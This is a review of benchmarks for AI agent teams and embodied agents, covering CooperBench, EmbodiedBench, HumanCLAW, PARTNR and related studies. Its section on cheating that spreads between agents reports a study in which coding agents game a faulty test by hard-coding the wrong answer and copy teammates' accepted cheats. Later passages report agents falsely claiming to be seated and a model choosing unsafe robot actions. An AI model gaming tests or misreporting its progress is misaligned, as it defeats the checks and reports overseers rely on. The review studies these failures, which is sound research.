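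In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, success would fall somewhat simply because more features had to work. Assuming that features succeed or fail independently, the two-agent result implies about 57% for three features and 47% for four. The reported rates are lower, which is consistent with coordination problems reducing success further.

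The gap between a single agent and a pair can depend on how the pair is organised. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising teams of agents, tests a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent solved 26 tasks and an ordinary pair solved 13, so the gap was as large as with earlier models. A pair organised by Relic, with no permanent leader, solved 28. Its two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is too large to dismiss.

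### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared solo agents and teams across many kinds of work. The revised version from 2026 covers nine models and six benchmarks. It includes four types of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an extra agent directs the others, as in a star.
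- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has both a leader and some direct discussion.

The table gives the average success rate of solo agents and the relative change for two kinds of team. On Finance Agent, for example, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Work | Solo | Independent team | Centralised team |
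|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Centralised teams beat independent teams on five of the six benchmarks, so some organisation usually helped, but they clearly beat the solo agent on only one. Decentralised teams outperformed the solo agent by 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the change in performance relative to the solo agent was −0.3%.

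A likely reason for the difference between finance and Minecraft is that finance questions are easier to divide into parts that agents can work on at the same time. In a question about a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Making a wall in PlanCraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the item, in that order. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, because the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

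Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and solo agents equal numbers of tokens, but their figures make this doubtful. Solo agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams averaged 27.7. Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 46.6% and 46.3% respectively, yet solo agents had three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which couldn't happen if both used the same number of tokens.

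If teams did have more computation, it could account for part of their gain in finance. Their losses in PlanCraft are harder to explain this way, since extra computation should have helped them. In the other studies too, a loss by a team with a larger budget is better evidence about the effect of cooperation than a win would be.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a solo agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule is plausible, because a strong solo agent leaves less room for improvement, and it fitted 94% of 16 model and benchmark combinations in software and command-line work. But the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. In their strictest test, the term that measures whether extra agents help less on tasks where solo agents score higher has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That test does support the unsurprising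 finding that systems score higher on tasks where solo agents also score higher.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Solo baselines can also reveal bad behaviour that appears only in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code for the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

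When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round, with each submission marked accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A benchmark that counted accepted submissions would score this as a large improvement in teamwork. The agents did adjust to one another, but they did so by copying a forbidden trick rather than by cooperating on the assigned task.

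Vaid's experiments also show that comparing a team with solo agents can easily mislead if their instructions differ. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The difference came from the team's instructions rather than from having teammates. Those instructions contained an extra sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to solo agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team's instructions, 4 of 68 team members cheated.

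Another control separates the effect of having a teammate from the effect of seeing an example. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. Most of the effect therefore comes from seeing a cheat that worked, and a team matters mainly because it lets one agent's cheat reach the others.

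The result holds for several models, but not all. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. 20% of warned agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

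Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it would start in ordinary use.

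### Tasks that one agent can't do

In these maze and coding tasks, agents can misunderstand each other, but they can't physically get in each other's way by blocking a corridor or taking the last plate. Two programmers with separate copies of the code don't conflict until they merge their changes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested embodied settings, where a team could do better or worse relative to an agent working alone, because a second body can carry a second object but also takes up space.

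Physical tasks can also make a solo baseline impossible. One agent can never collect coal in COOP²'s gathering game, and beating a score of zero is weak evidence of how well a team cooperated. COOP²'s teams without messages are a useful comparison, but they still have more than one agent. CoCoBench's centralised mode is a closer substitute because it keeps the physical job the same but has only one decision-maker. An ordinary solo baseline still works where one body can do the whole job. MECoBench, for example, compares one agent with two on household chores.

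## EmbodiedBench: what images and physical actions test in a single agent

EmbodiedBench tests how well a single agent can find its way around, recognise objects and pick them up. An agent in a household team needs these abilities before it can help the others. Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2025 with results for 19 models that accept images. The version published later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 24 models.

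### Four environments and six abilities

The benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four environments. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat consist of household chores, such as putting a book on a desk. In EB-Navigation, the agent moves in small steps through a room towards an object, and in EB-Manipulation it controls a robot arm.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent chooses from | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 171 to 298 named skills, depending on the room's objects | 30 |
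| EB-Habitat | 300 | 70 named skills | 30 |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | Eight small movements of the body or camera | 20 |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | Commands of seven numbers for the arm | 15 |

A skill in EB-ALFRED combines one of eight verbs, such as "find", "pick up" or "slice", with an object. If the agent chooses "find an apple", the simulator takes it to an apple. Search is harder in EB-Habitat because the agent can only go to places that hold things, such as tables and cabinets, and may have to visit several before it finds the apple.

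Yang and colleagues also sort the tasks into six subsets, each meant to test a different ability:

- **Base** tasks are ordinary chores of low to medium difficulty.
- **Common sense** tasks refer to objects indirectly. A fridge, for example, becomes something that keeps food fresh for several days.
- **Complex instruction** tasks surround the request with longer text, some of it irrelevant.
- **Spatial awareness** tasks identify an object by its position relative to other objects.
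- **Visual appearance** tasks identify an object by its colour or shape.
- **Long horizon** tasks need many actions, typically more than 15 in EB-ALFRED.

EB-Navigation has no spatial subset, and EB-Manipulation has no long-horizon subset. Each subset contains only 36 to 60 tasks, so a ten-point gap between two models on one subset can be a difference of about five tasks.

### From an image to an action

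At each planning step, the agent receives the instruction, the current camera image, a written history of its actions and their results, and some worked examples. It then writes a response in a fixed format, in which it describes the image, reflects on what it has done so far, reasons about how to reach the goal, writes a plan in ordinary language, and converts the plan into actions the simulator can carry out.

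A plan can contain several actions, which saves calls to the model, especially in navigation, where one small movement hardly changes the image. The simulator carries out the actions in order, and if one fails, the agent has to plan again from the new situation.

The cycle is the same in all four environments, but the last step is much harder in some than in others. To pick up an apple in EB-ALFRED, the agent selects "pick up the apple" from the menu, and the simulator does the rest. In EB-Manipulation, a single command looks like this:

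$$[57,\ 61,\ 20,\ 10,\ 60,\ 25,\ 1]$$

For the position, Yang and colleagues divide each of the three directions into 100 bins, so that the model can write a whole number instead of an exact distance. For the orientation, they divide each of the three angles into 120 bins, or three degrees per bin over a full turn. The gripper is either open or closed, so there are

$$100^3 \times 120^3 \times 2 \approx 3.5 \text{ trillion}$$

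possible commands, compared with at most 298 skills in EB-ALFRED. An agent that picked skills at random would occasionally do something useful. Random arm commands would almost never move the right object.

To help the agent control the arm, a detection program draws numbered boxes around the objects in the image. The prompt also lists the objects' estimated positions, so the agent doesn't have to judge depth from the picture. It still has to work out which numbered object the instruction refers to and how the gripper should approach it.

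### The 2025 results

In the early results, which are now dated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on household tasks, with 64.0% on EB-ALFRED and 68.0% on EB-Habitat. GPT-4o led the other two environments, with 57.7% on navigation and 28.9% on manipulation. No model in the ICML version scored above 28.9% on manipulation.

The results are more mixed than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that long-horizon planning was consistently the hardest ability. Some models did much worse on long tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 56.7% of base navigation tasks and 5.0% of long ones, but GPT-4o scored 55.0% on both. In EB-Habitat, GPT-4o solved 64% of long tasks and only 36% of those that identified objects by position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse on these spatial tasks than on the long ones.

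### Running the benchmark without images

In the paper's most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the images from the prompt and reran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the text alone. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Environment | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
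| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Images made almost no difference to GPT-4o's average score on the household tasks. With 300 tasks per environment, changes of two or three points could easily be chance. Even on the subset of tasks that identify objects by colour or shape, GPT-4o's score rose without images, from 46% to 52% in EB-ALFRED and from 68% to 74% in EB-Habitat.

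The text already contains most of what the agent needs. The menu of skills names the objects, and the simulator does the searching when the agent chooses "find". After each action, the agent receives written feedback on whether it worked, which in EB-ALFRED may include the reason for a failure. To put a book on a desk, an agent can find a book, pick it up, find a desk and put the book down without looking at the room. Many instructions that mention a colour or shape probably fit only one object on the menu.

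So for these two models, about half of this embodied benchmark worked as a text benchmark, even though it included images. Images could still help with chores. GPT-4o failed more than 40% of the tasks with or without them, and a model that understood images better might have used them to solve some of those.

GPT-4o's performance on long tasks in EB-Habitat is an exception to the averages. Without images, its success rate fell from 64% to 36%, or from 32 tasks to 18. An image shows what is on a table, while an agent that can't see presumably has to try picking things up and read the error messages. The 30-step limit on a long task leaves little room for failed attempts. This explanation is tentative, because GPT-4o-mini scored 14% with or without images.

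Navigation is different because the text can't replace the image. It doesn't tell the agent its own position, and the list of available actions contains the same eight movements whatever the target is. Without images, GPT-4o's success on long navigation tasks dropped from 55% to zero.

Without images, GPT-4o kept more than half of its success rate in manipulation, probably because the prompt still listed where the objects were. Yang and colleagues summarise the loss on low-level tasks as 40% to 70%, which fits GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini. Without images, GPT-4o-mini lost 75% of its navigation successes and did slightly better at manipulation, but it solved so few manipulation tasks (11 with images and 15 without) that the difference means little.

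The same problem could affect tests of teams, since most of them also use named skills. An agent may receive an image at every step but decide from the menu and the feedback. Chen and colleagues check for this in CoCoBench by testing teams without the images.

### Feedback, detection boxes and failed episodes

Yang and colleagues also removed other parts of the prompt, testing only on the base tasks. In EB-ALFRED, removing the written feedback lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing all ten worked examples lowered it to around 40%. The feedback and examples affected these models' success more than the images did.

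In EB-Manipulation, removing the detection boxes cut GPT-4o's success rate from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude's from 37.5% to 29.2%. With only 48 tasks, that is six fewer successes for GPT-4o and four fewer for Claude, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

More visual information didn't always help. Both models did worse with images smaller or larger than 500 by 500 pixels, and adding images from the previous two steps tended to confuse them about the current state. But putting images into the worked examples raised Claude's success rate by 16.7 points. These images showed how a successful arm command related to the position of an object.

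To find out why agents failed, Yang and colleagues examined 110 failed GPT-4o episodes, ten from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation. They classified each error by the stage of the cycle where it occurred. Errors in describing the image count as perception errors, errors in reflection or reasoning as reasoning errors, and errors in either version of the plan as planning errors.

| Type of error | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
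|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4% | 33% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 23% |
| Planning | 55% | 44% |

The low share of perception errors in EB-ALFRED is consistent with the results of the experiment without images. The agents mostly left out necessary steps (23%), chose invalid actions (22%), failed to detect earlier mistakes (17%) or stopped because they incorrectly identified the task as finished (13%). In an example on the EmbodiedBench project page, an agent kept handling the first book when it should have looked for a second one.

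The error analysis may undercount perception errors in EB-Manipulation. The largest group of planning errors there is inaccurate arm movements, which a model would also make if it misjudged where an object was. Errors are classified by what the agent wrote, so if its description doesn't show the misjudgment, the error may be counted as a planning error.

### Which environments are still hard

In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on all four environments. They tested each model alone and with access to more than 100 external programs for jobs such as recognising objects, planning and controlling movement. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models.

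| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 48 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 57 | 57 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 | 82 | 67 | 55 | 38 |
| Claude 4.6 | 81 | 67 | 62 | 37 |
| Claude 4.6 with tools | 92 | 77 | 85 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 23 | 42 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 72 | 39 | 80 | 27 |

GPT-4o scored 8 to 12 points lower here than in the original paper in three of the four environments, so it's safer to compare models within this table than with the 2025 results. Claude 4.6 did much better than GPT-4o on the chores but only slightly better on manipulation. Without tools, it solved only 40% of the spatial tasks and 46% of the long ones in EB-Habitat.

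With tools, all eight models, including the small Qwen3-8B, scored 80% to 85% on navigation. Since weak and strong models scored so similarly, the tools probably do most of the navigating. Tools raised manipulation scores by only 7 points on average, which suggests that precise control is harder to hand over to a separate program.

Models have also become better at navigation on their own. *RoboFoundry* (2026), which presents a system for agents that learn from their own experience, reports that GPT-6 Astra alone solved 77.0% of the EB-Navigation tasks and 60.0% of the long ones. Adding the system raised the average to 80.3%. The EmbodiedBench (2026) challenge at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, used only EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation and allowed only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It was a contest to improve small models, so its ranking doesn't measure what the strongest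 models can do.

Other benchmarks better measure how well current models control a robot arm. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts at tasks such as lifting a trophy or placing a box of tea on a stand, while Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58. The best general-purpose models can therefore now do simple manipulation tasks, though weaker models still do much worse.

Results are lower on a wider mix of tasks. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on 182 manipulation tasks from 13 sources. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 47.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 44.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.8%. Opus 5.5 could pick up and stack cubes but couldn't insert a peg or plug in a charger, which had to be within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of the correct position.

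The same study includes 40 household tasks from ALFRED, the dataset behind EB-ALFRED, and from the related ALFWorld. GPT-6 Astra solved 29 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 30, while the three models with public weights solved between four and eight. In some of the failures, the plan was sensible but the agent picked the wrong simulator label, as with the misnamed dispenser in Collab-Overcooked. For example, DeepSeek's model cleaned the soap and put it in the "Bathtub", but the goal required the "BathtubBasin". Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same choice at first, then picked the soap up again and moved it.

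Success in a simulator also doesn't make a model safe to use with a real robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the public entries on RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark. The study's researchers had to stop their trials on a real robot because the model chose unsafe actions.

### Perfect information doesn't guarantee success

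Two studies suggest that giving agents an exact description of the world often doesn't fix most of their failures, which would mean that misreading images often isn't the main cause.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) used a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox, a wooden board with four movable parts. Each part has two positions, and some parts block others. The agent has to find out how the parts depend on one another and move a target part within 20 steps. OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move, and a robot arm moved it.

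The model received a photograph, a photograph with depth information, or an exact written list of the parts' positions. It solved eight of ten puzzles with each kind of input, but needed 11 steps to reach that success rate with plain photographs and 15 with the list. Good understanding of the photographs doesn't explain the difference, since the model misjudged the result of its action in about 22% of steps with photographs and 5% with the list.

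Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping. To test this, they simulated the puzzle in text with GPT-4o and reported the wrong result for some actions. The model solved 23% of puzzles when all the reports were accurate and about 66% when 40% of them were wrong. Its success rate fell when the share of wrong reports rose above 40%.

Zenkri and Brock attribute the improvement to less repetition. Better information can't explain it, because a report that is wrong 40% of the time gives the agent very little information. With accurate reports, the model repeated a sequence of three or more actions in about 80% of attempts. It would try some parts, see that nothing had changed, and later try them in the same order again. False reports made these loops less common, apparently because they gave the model a reason to try something else.

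Ten attempts per type of input are too few to establish a difference of four steps, and the simulation used a different model from the robot experiment. Both models are also old, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge, and newer ones may not get stuck in the same way. The study is most useful as a warning that an agent's success rate can be higher with images for reasons unrelated to how well it sees.

The second study, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested agents using current models on 456 hard robot tasks, including furniture assembly and dexterous manipulation. The agents could control the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a separate control policy. In the standard setting they received only the robot's sensor data, and in most tasks they couldn't start again after a mistake. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 34% of the tasks. The sample deliberately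 left out tasks that looked easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

Agents also attempted 391 of these tasks in a privileged setting, where they could read the simulator's exact state and restart any number of times. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the tasks this way and 30% in the standard setting. Wang and colleagues then tested the two advantages separately and found that restarts helped more than exact knowledge of where the objects were. In steps that required precision, restarts helped, but exact knowledge alone did not. The model could often find a movement that worked if it had enough attempts, but it couldn't reliably get it right the first time, and a real robot may not be able to try again after a mistake such as dropping a glass.

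Time pressure also lowered scores. On 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulator paused while the model chose its next action, and 17 when the simulator kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. EmbodiedBench's simulators pause between actions, so the benchmark doesn't test this difficulty.

### HumanCLAW and awareness of one's own body

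Named skills largely rule out clumsy movement as a cause of failure, but they also remove many of the agent's decisions. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, looked for a compromise between ruling out clumsy movement and leaving decisions to the agent.

The agent controls a simulated human body. Every half second, it receives an image from the body's viewpoint and a written history, and picks one of eight simple skills, such as walking, turning, stepping back or sitting. It also sets a number, such as the angle of a turn. A separate model produces the full-body movement, and the simulator applies gravity and collisions. The body can walk into a wall or knock over a chair, but it can't lose its balance.

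Handing over the movement in this way seems sensible, since Anthropic reports that the frontier models in its robot tests couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. In *HumanCLAW*, however, "sit" only lowers the body wherever it is. To sit on a sofa, the agent has to walk up to it, turn its back to it and then sit.

The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 houses. In each episode, the agent must find an object and stop within 20 centimetres of it. In 597 episodes, the object is a bed, couch or toilet, and the agent must also sit on it. The table gives the success rate, in percent, at each stage for four of the nine models.

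| Model | Found it | Reached it | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9 | 42.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1 | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

The strongest models failed more often at exploring and at locating their own body than at recognising objects. The target appeared in Gemini 3.1's view in 69.9% of episodes, and the model acknowledged it in 64.9%. Some agents explored badly and never brought the target into view, while others found it but then failed to locate their own body.

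Across all nine models, agents found the target in 5,473 episodes but failed to reach it in 68% of those. In 30% of these failures, the agent stopped too far away and announced that it had arrived. In another 20%, it had arrived but kept walking, and in 14% it was stuck against an obstacle and kept trying to move forward. Similarly, of the 513 episodes in which an agent reached the seat but failed to sit on it, 58% ended with the agent sitting down where there was no seat.

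Siyao and colleagues call the missing ability embodied self-awareness. That diagnosis is plausible, but the interface is also part of the problem. A person can feel when they back into a sofa, but these agents get no signal of contact or posture and have to infer everything about their bodies from a camera that mostly doesn't show them. An agent with a sense of touch might avoid many of these errors without reasoning any better.

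The scores also depend on the software around the model. Before the body moves, a second prompt checks each proposed skill for problems such as walking into an obstacle or stopping too early. In a test on 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B, removing this check cut the rate of reaching the target from 27% to 2%, and no agent sat down. Giving the model its last ten images instead of only the current one halved the rate of reaching the target. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier models in EmbodiedBench.

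Newer models still have difficulty sitting. Huang and colleagues included eight of the sitting tasks in their October 2026 comparison, and none of the ten models solved any. In five of the eight, GPT-6 Astra got within 20 centimetres of the target and tried to sit, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. On one couch task, Gemini reported that it was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that it wasn't. Huang and colleagues ran the models in their own simpler program, which may partly explain the failures.

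### What one agent's score says about a team

Yang and colleagues list multi-agent collaboration as a direction for future work. EmbodiedBench measures only prerequisites for collaboration, and which of them matter depends on the team task. When a team benchmark's simulator handles walking and grasping, a poor score on EB-Manipulation is weak evidence of how the team will do. Results on EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat are more relevant, since those environments also leave movement to the simulator and mainly test planning.

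Single-agent scores can help to show whether a team fails because its agents cooperate poorly or because they make mistakes individually. Suppose two agents must each complete half of a chore, and an agent working alone completes such a half 77% of the time. If the two succeed or fail independently, they will finish the chore about $0.77^2 \approx 59\%$ of the time, even with flawless cooperation. A team that scores 55% may therefore have no trouble cooperating, while a score of 30% would suggest that its agents cooperate poorly.

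The relation is looser in practice, because teammates can make up for each other's weaknesses or make them worse. An agent that doesn't realise it is stuck behind a table could learn this from a partner who can see it. But an agent that wrongly believes it has put the cup away, like those in EB-ALFRED that stopped too early, may tell its partner so and lead it to plan as if the cup were on the shelf. Only a test with two agents can measure whether the partner checks the shelf or trusts the message.

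## Teams in simulated homes and open worlds

PARTNR, which Chang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, puts two agents in the same house. One controls a humanoid figure that stands in for a person, and the other controls a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Both get the same instruction, such as "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink", without being told how to divide the work.

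### How PARTNR makes and checks its tasks

A language model wrote most of the tasks. Chang and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B a list of a house's rooms, furniture and available objects, and asked it for a chore and a starting place for each object. A program then tried to set up the scene in the simulator and rejected chores that couldn't work, such as clearing the living room in a house without one. The team had to drop or edit about 90% of the first attempts, which left 1,000 tasks that people had checked. The model then adapted these to other houses, for example by turning a chore about dishes in the living room into one about toys in the bedroom. Only about 10% of the adapted chores needed dropping or editing, so this method could produce 100,000 tasks.

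Each chore also needs its own scoring program, which another language model wrote. For the instruction to put the toys in the toy box and then set the plants next to each other on the shelf, the program checks that each toy is in the box, that each plant is on a shelf, that the plants are side by side, and that the toys were done first. The room has two shelves, so the program has to accept either. About half the programs were correct when the model wrote them from scratch, compared with 92% when it also saw a corrected program for a similar chore. About 90% of the instructions were sound too, so roughly 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 83% of the automatically generated tasks are usable without correction. The figure is 98% for the validation and test sets, where people checked every task.

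PARTNR has four types of task. Constraint-free tasks can be split in any way. Spatial tasks require objects to be arranged in a particular way, such as books side by side, and temporal tasks require steps to be done in a particular order. Heterogeneous tasks include something the robot can't do, such as switching on a lamp, so it needs its humanoid partner. The humanoid can do everything the robot can, so it could finish even these tasks alone.

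The language models that plan for the two bodies read a text list of the rooms, the furniture in each room and the objects on each piece of furniture, with details such as whether a cup is clean. They also read a history of their own actions. They then choose high-level actions, such as exploring a room or picking up an object. The software allows only valid actions on objects the agent has seen, which rules out mistakes like the misnamed dispenser in Collab-Overcooked. The agents usually know the layout of the house but have to find the objects.

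### When two agents are slower than one

The table gives the main results. All the model-only teams use Llama-3.1-70B. Steps measure simulator time, and both bodies can move during each step.

| Who does the chores | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2,519 | 73% |
| One model controlling both bodies | 2,298 | 74% |
| Two agents | 3,295 | 73% |
| Two agents, with learned movement skills | 6,495 | 57% |
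| The same, with objects identified from camera images | 12,491 | 30% |
| One person | 3,047 | 93% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 93% |
| A person and Llama-3.1-70B | 4,268 | 91% |
| A person and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 3,443 | 92% |

Although two agents could work at once, they took 31% longer than one agent and succeeded equally often. In the second row, a single model controlling two bodies was only 9% faster than an agent with one body, so the second body helped this model little even when there was no partner to misunderstand. Splitting control of the two bodies between two agents added 43% to the time. Some of that increase comes from poor coordination and some from each agent having less information, because the single model knew the state of both bodies.

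Chang and colleagues also measured extraneous effort, the share of successful actions that didn't bring the task closer to completion. It was 300% higher with two agents than with one, as agents moved irrelevant objects or repeated what their partner had already done.

Two people working together were 22% faster than one person alone, although their extraneous effort was higher, at 15% against 9%. When a person worked with a model, extraneous effort was only 12% or 13%, but the work took longer than for one person alone. Wasted actions therefore can't fully explain the slowdown, and slow responses probably matter too. The fine-tuned model chose its actions 8.6 times faster than the large one and did 26% of the work, compared with 16% for the large model.

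Mixed pairs are hard to judge by success rate, because a person can repair a robot's mistakes. Chang and colleagues also compare a human success rate of 93% with 30% for models, which exaggerates the difference in planning and teamwork because some of the models' failures came from failed grasps and misidentified furniture. With reliable skills and perception, the models reached 73%. The human rate may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers had removed tasks that people failed to solve in six attempts.

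### Newer models and a closer look at the partner

Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, reran PARTNR at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with newer models, again using text. In the standard two-agent setting, OpenAI's o3-mini had a success rate of 77%, compared with 73% for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. This rate is probably the usual share of completed tasks, although they describe it as the share of individual decisions that worked. They list PARTNR's own Llama results in the same column, and the spread of their figures matches what a single yes-or-no result per task would produce. It would take about 900 tasks per model to rule out chance as the explanation for a four-point gap. Li and colleagues ran each model for ten hours and don't report how many tasks it attempted.

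Coordination still slowed the newer models. GPT-4o took 2,036 steps when it controlled both bodies and 5,375 as two separate agents. For o3-mini, the figures were 2,815 and 4,977. When the agents knew where the objects were, however, two o3-mini agents were slightly faster than one controlling both bodies. The times vary a lot between tasks, but this fits the idea that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what a partner has already found.

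Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested that idea more directly in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* They point out that PARTNR's robot also received everything the humanoid could see, which a real robot would not. They removed this information and then restored some of it in separate pieces, across 1,000 tasks and four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. The agents never exchanged plans or requests.

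Letting an agent see what its partner was doing while they were in the same room reduced extraneous effort for every model. Letting the two merge their knowledge of where objects were cut the time by up to 25%, with little change in success. Asking each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own did harm. It lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time, and planning around a wrong guess may well be worse than not guessing. (The prediction prompt also described the partner's skills, so the effect may not come from prediction alone.)

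So agents can cooperate to some extent with neither messages nor much insight into a partner's intentions.

### Adding a way to talk

Agents in the original PARTNR cannot send each other messages. To study communication, Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) added a "talk" action in *LLawCo* and called the extended benchmark PARTNR-Dialog. They tried three existing ways of using the action: agents hold three rounds of discussion at the start and then work in silence, draft a message at every planning step and decide whether to send it, or treat talking as one of the available actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

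| Model | Silent | Discussion at the start | Draft at every step | Talk on the menu | Trained to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73 | 66 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 | 56 | 42 | 60 | 61 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 64 | 69 | 62 | 70 | 74 |

Without training, talking lowered success in nine of the 12 cases. The last column shows results for Zhou and colleagues' own method. A model reads records of failed attempts and sums up what went wrong in up to five rules, such as keeping accurate track of where objects are. The researchers then train it on successful attempts that followed the rules. Trained teams that talk beat untrained silent teams for three of the four models. But these teams differ in both training and talking, so a silent team with the same kind of training would be needed to show how much of the gain comes from talking.

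Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, also found that teams that talked completed fewer tasks than silent ones, using a separate dialogue extension and three older models. Talking did cut conflicts, in which both agents, planning at the same moment, choose the same action on the same object, by 41 to 93 percentage points. Agents can avoid conflicts by agreeing that one takes the kitchen and the other the bedroom, but they can still fail the task by putting the wrong cup on the wrong table.

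### MECoBench's chores, teams and measures

MECoBench's agents see the house, whereas PARTNR's planners work from a text description. Liu and colleagues published MECoBench in 2026 and built it in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments. Its 96 chores come from eight templates, such as preparing a coffee table for an evening of games. Each chore has a parallel version, in which agents move freely, and a sequential version, in which they stay in separate rooms and hand objects to each other, for a total of 192 test cases.

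In each round, an agent receives its four camera views, its own notes, recent messages and the list of goals. It can send a message before it describes an action in words, such as grabbing the purple book on the kitchen table. A separate model call matches the description to one of the objects in view.

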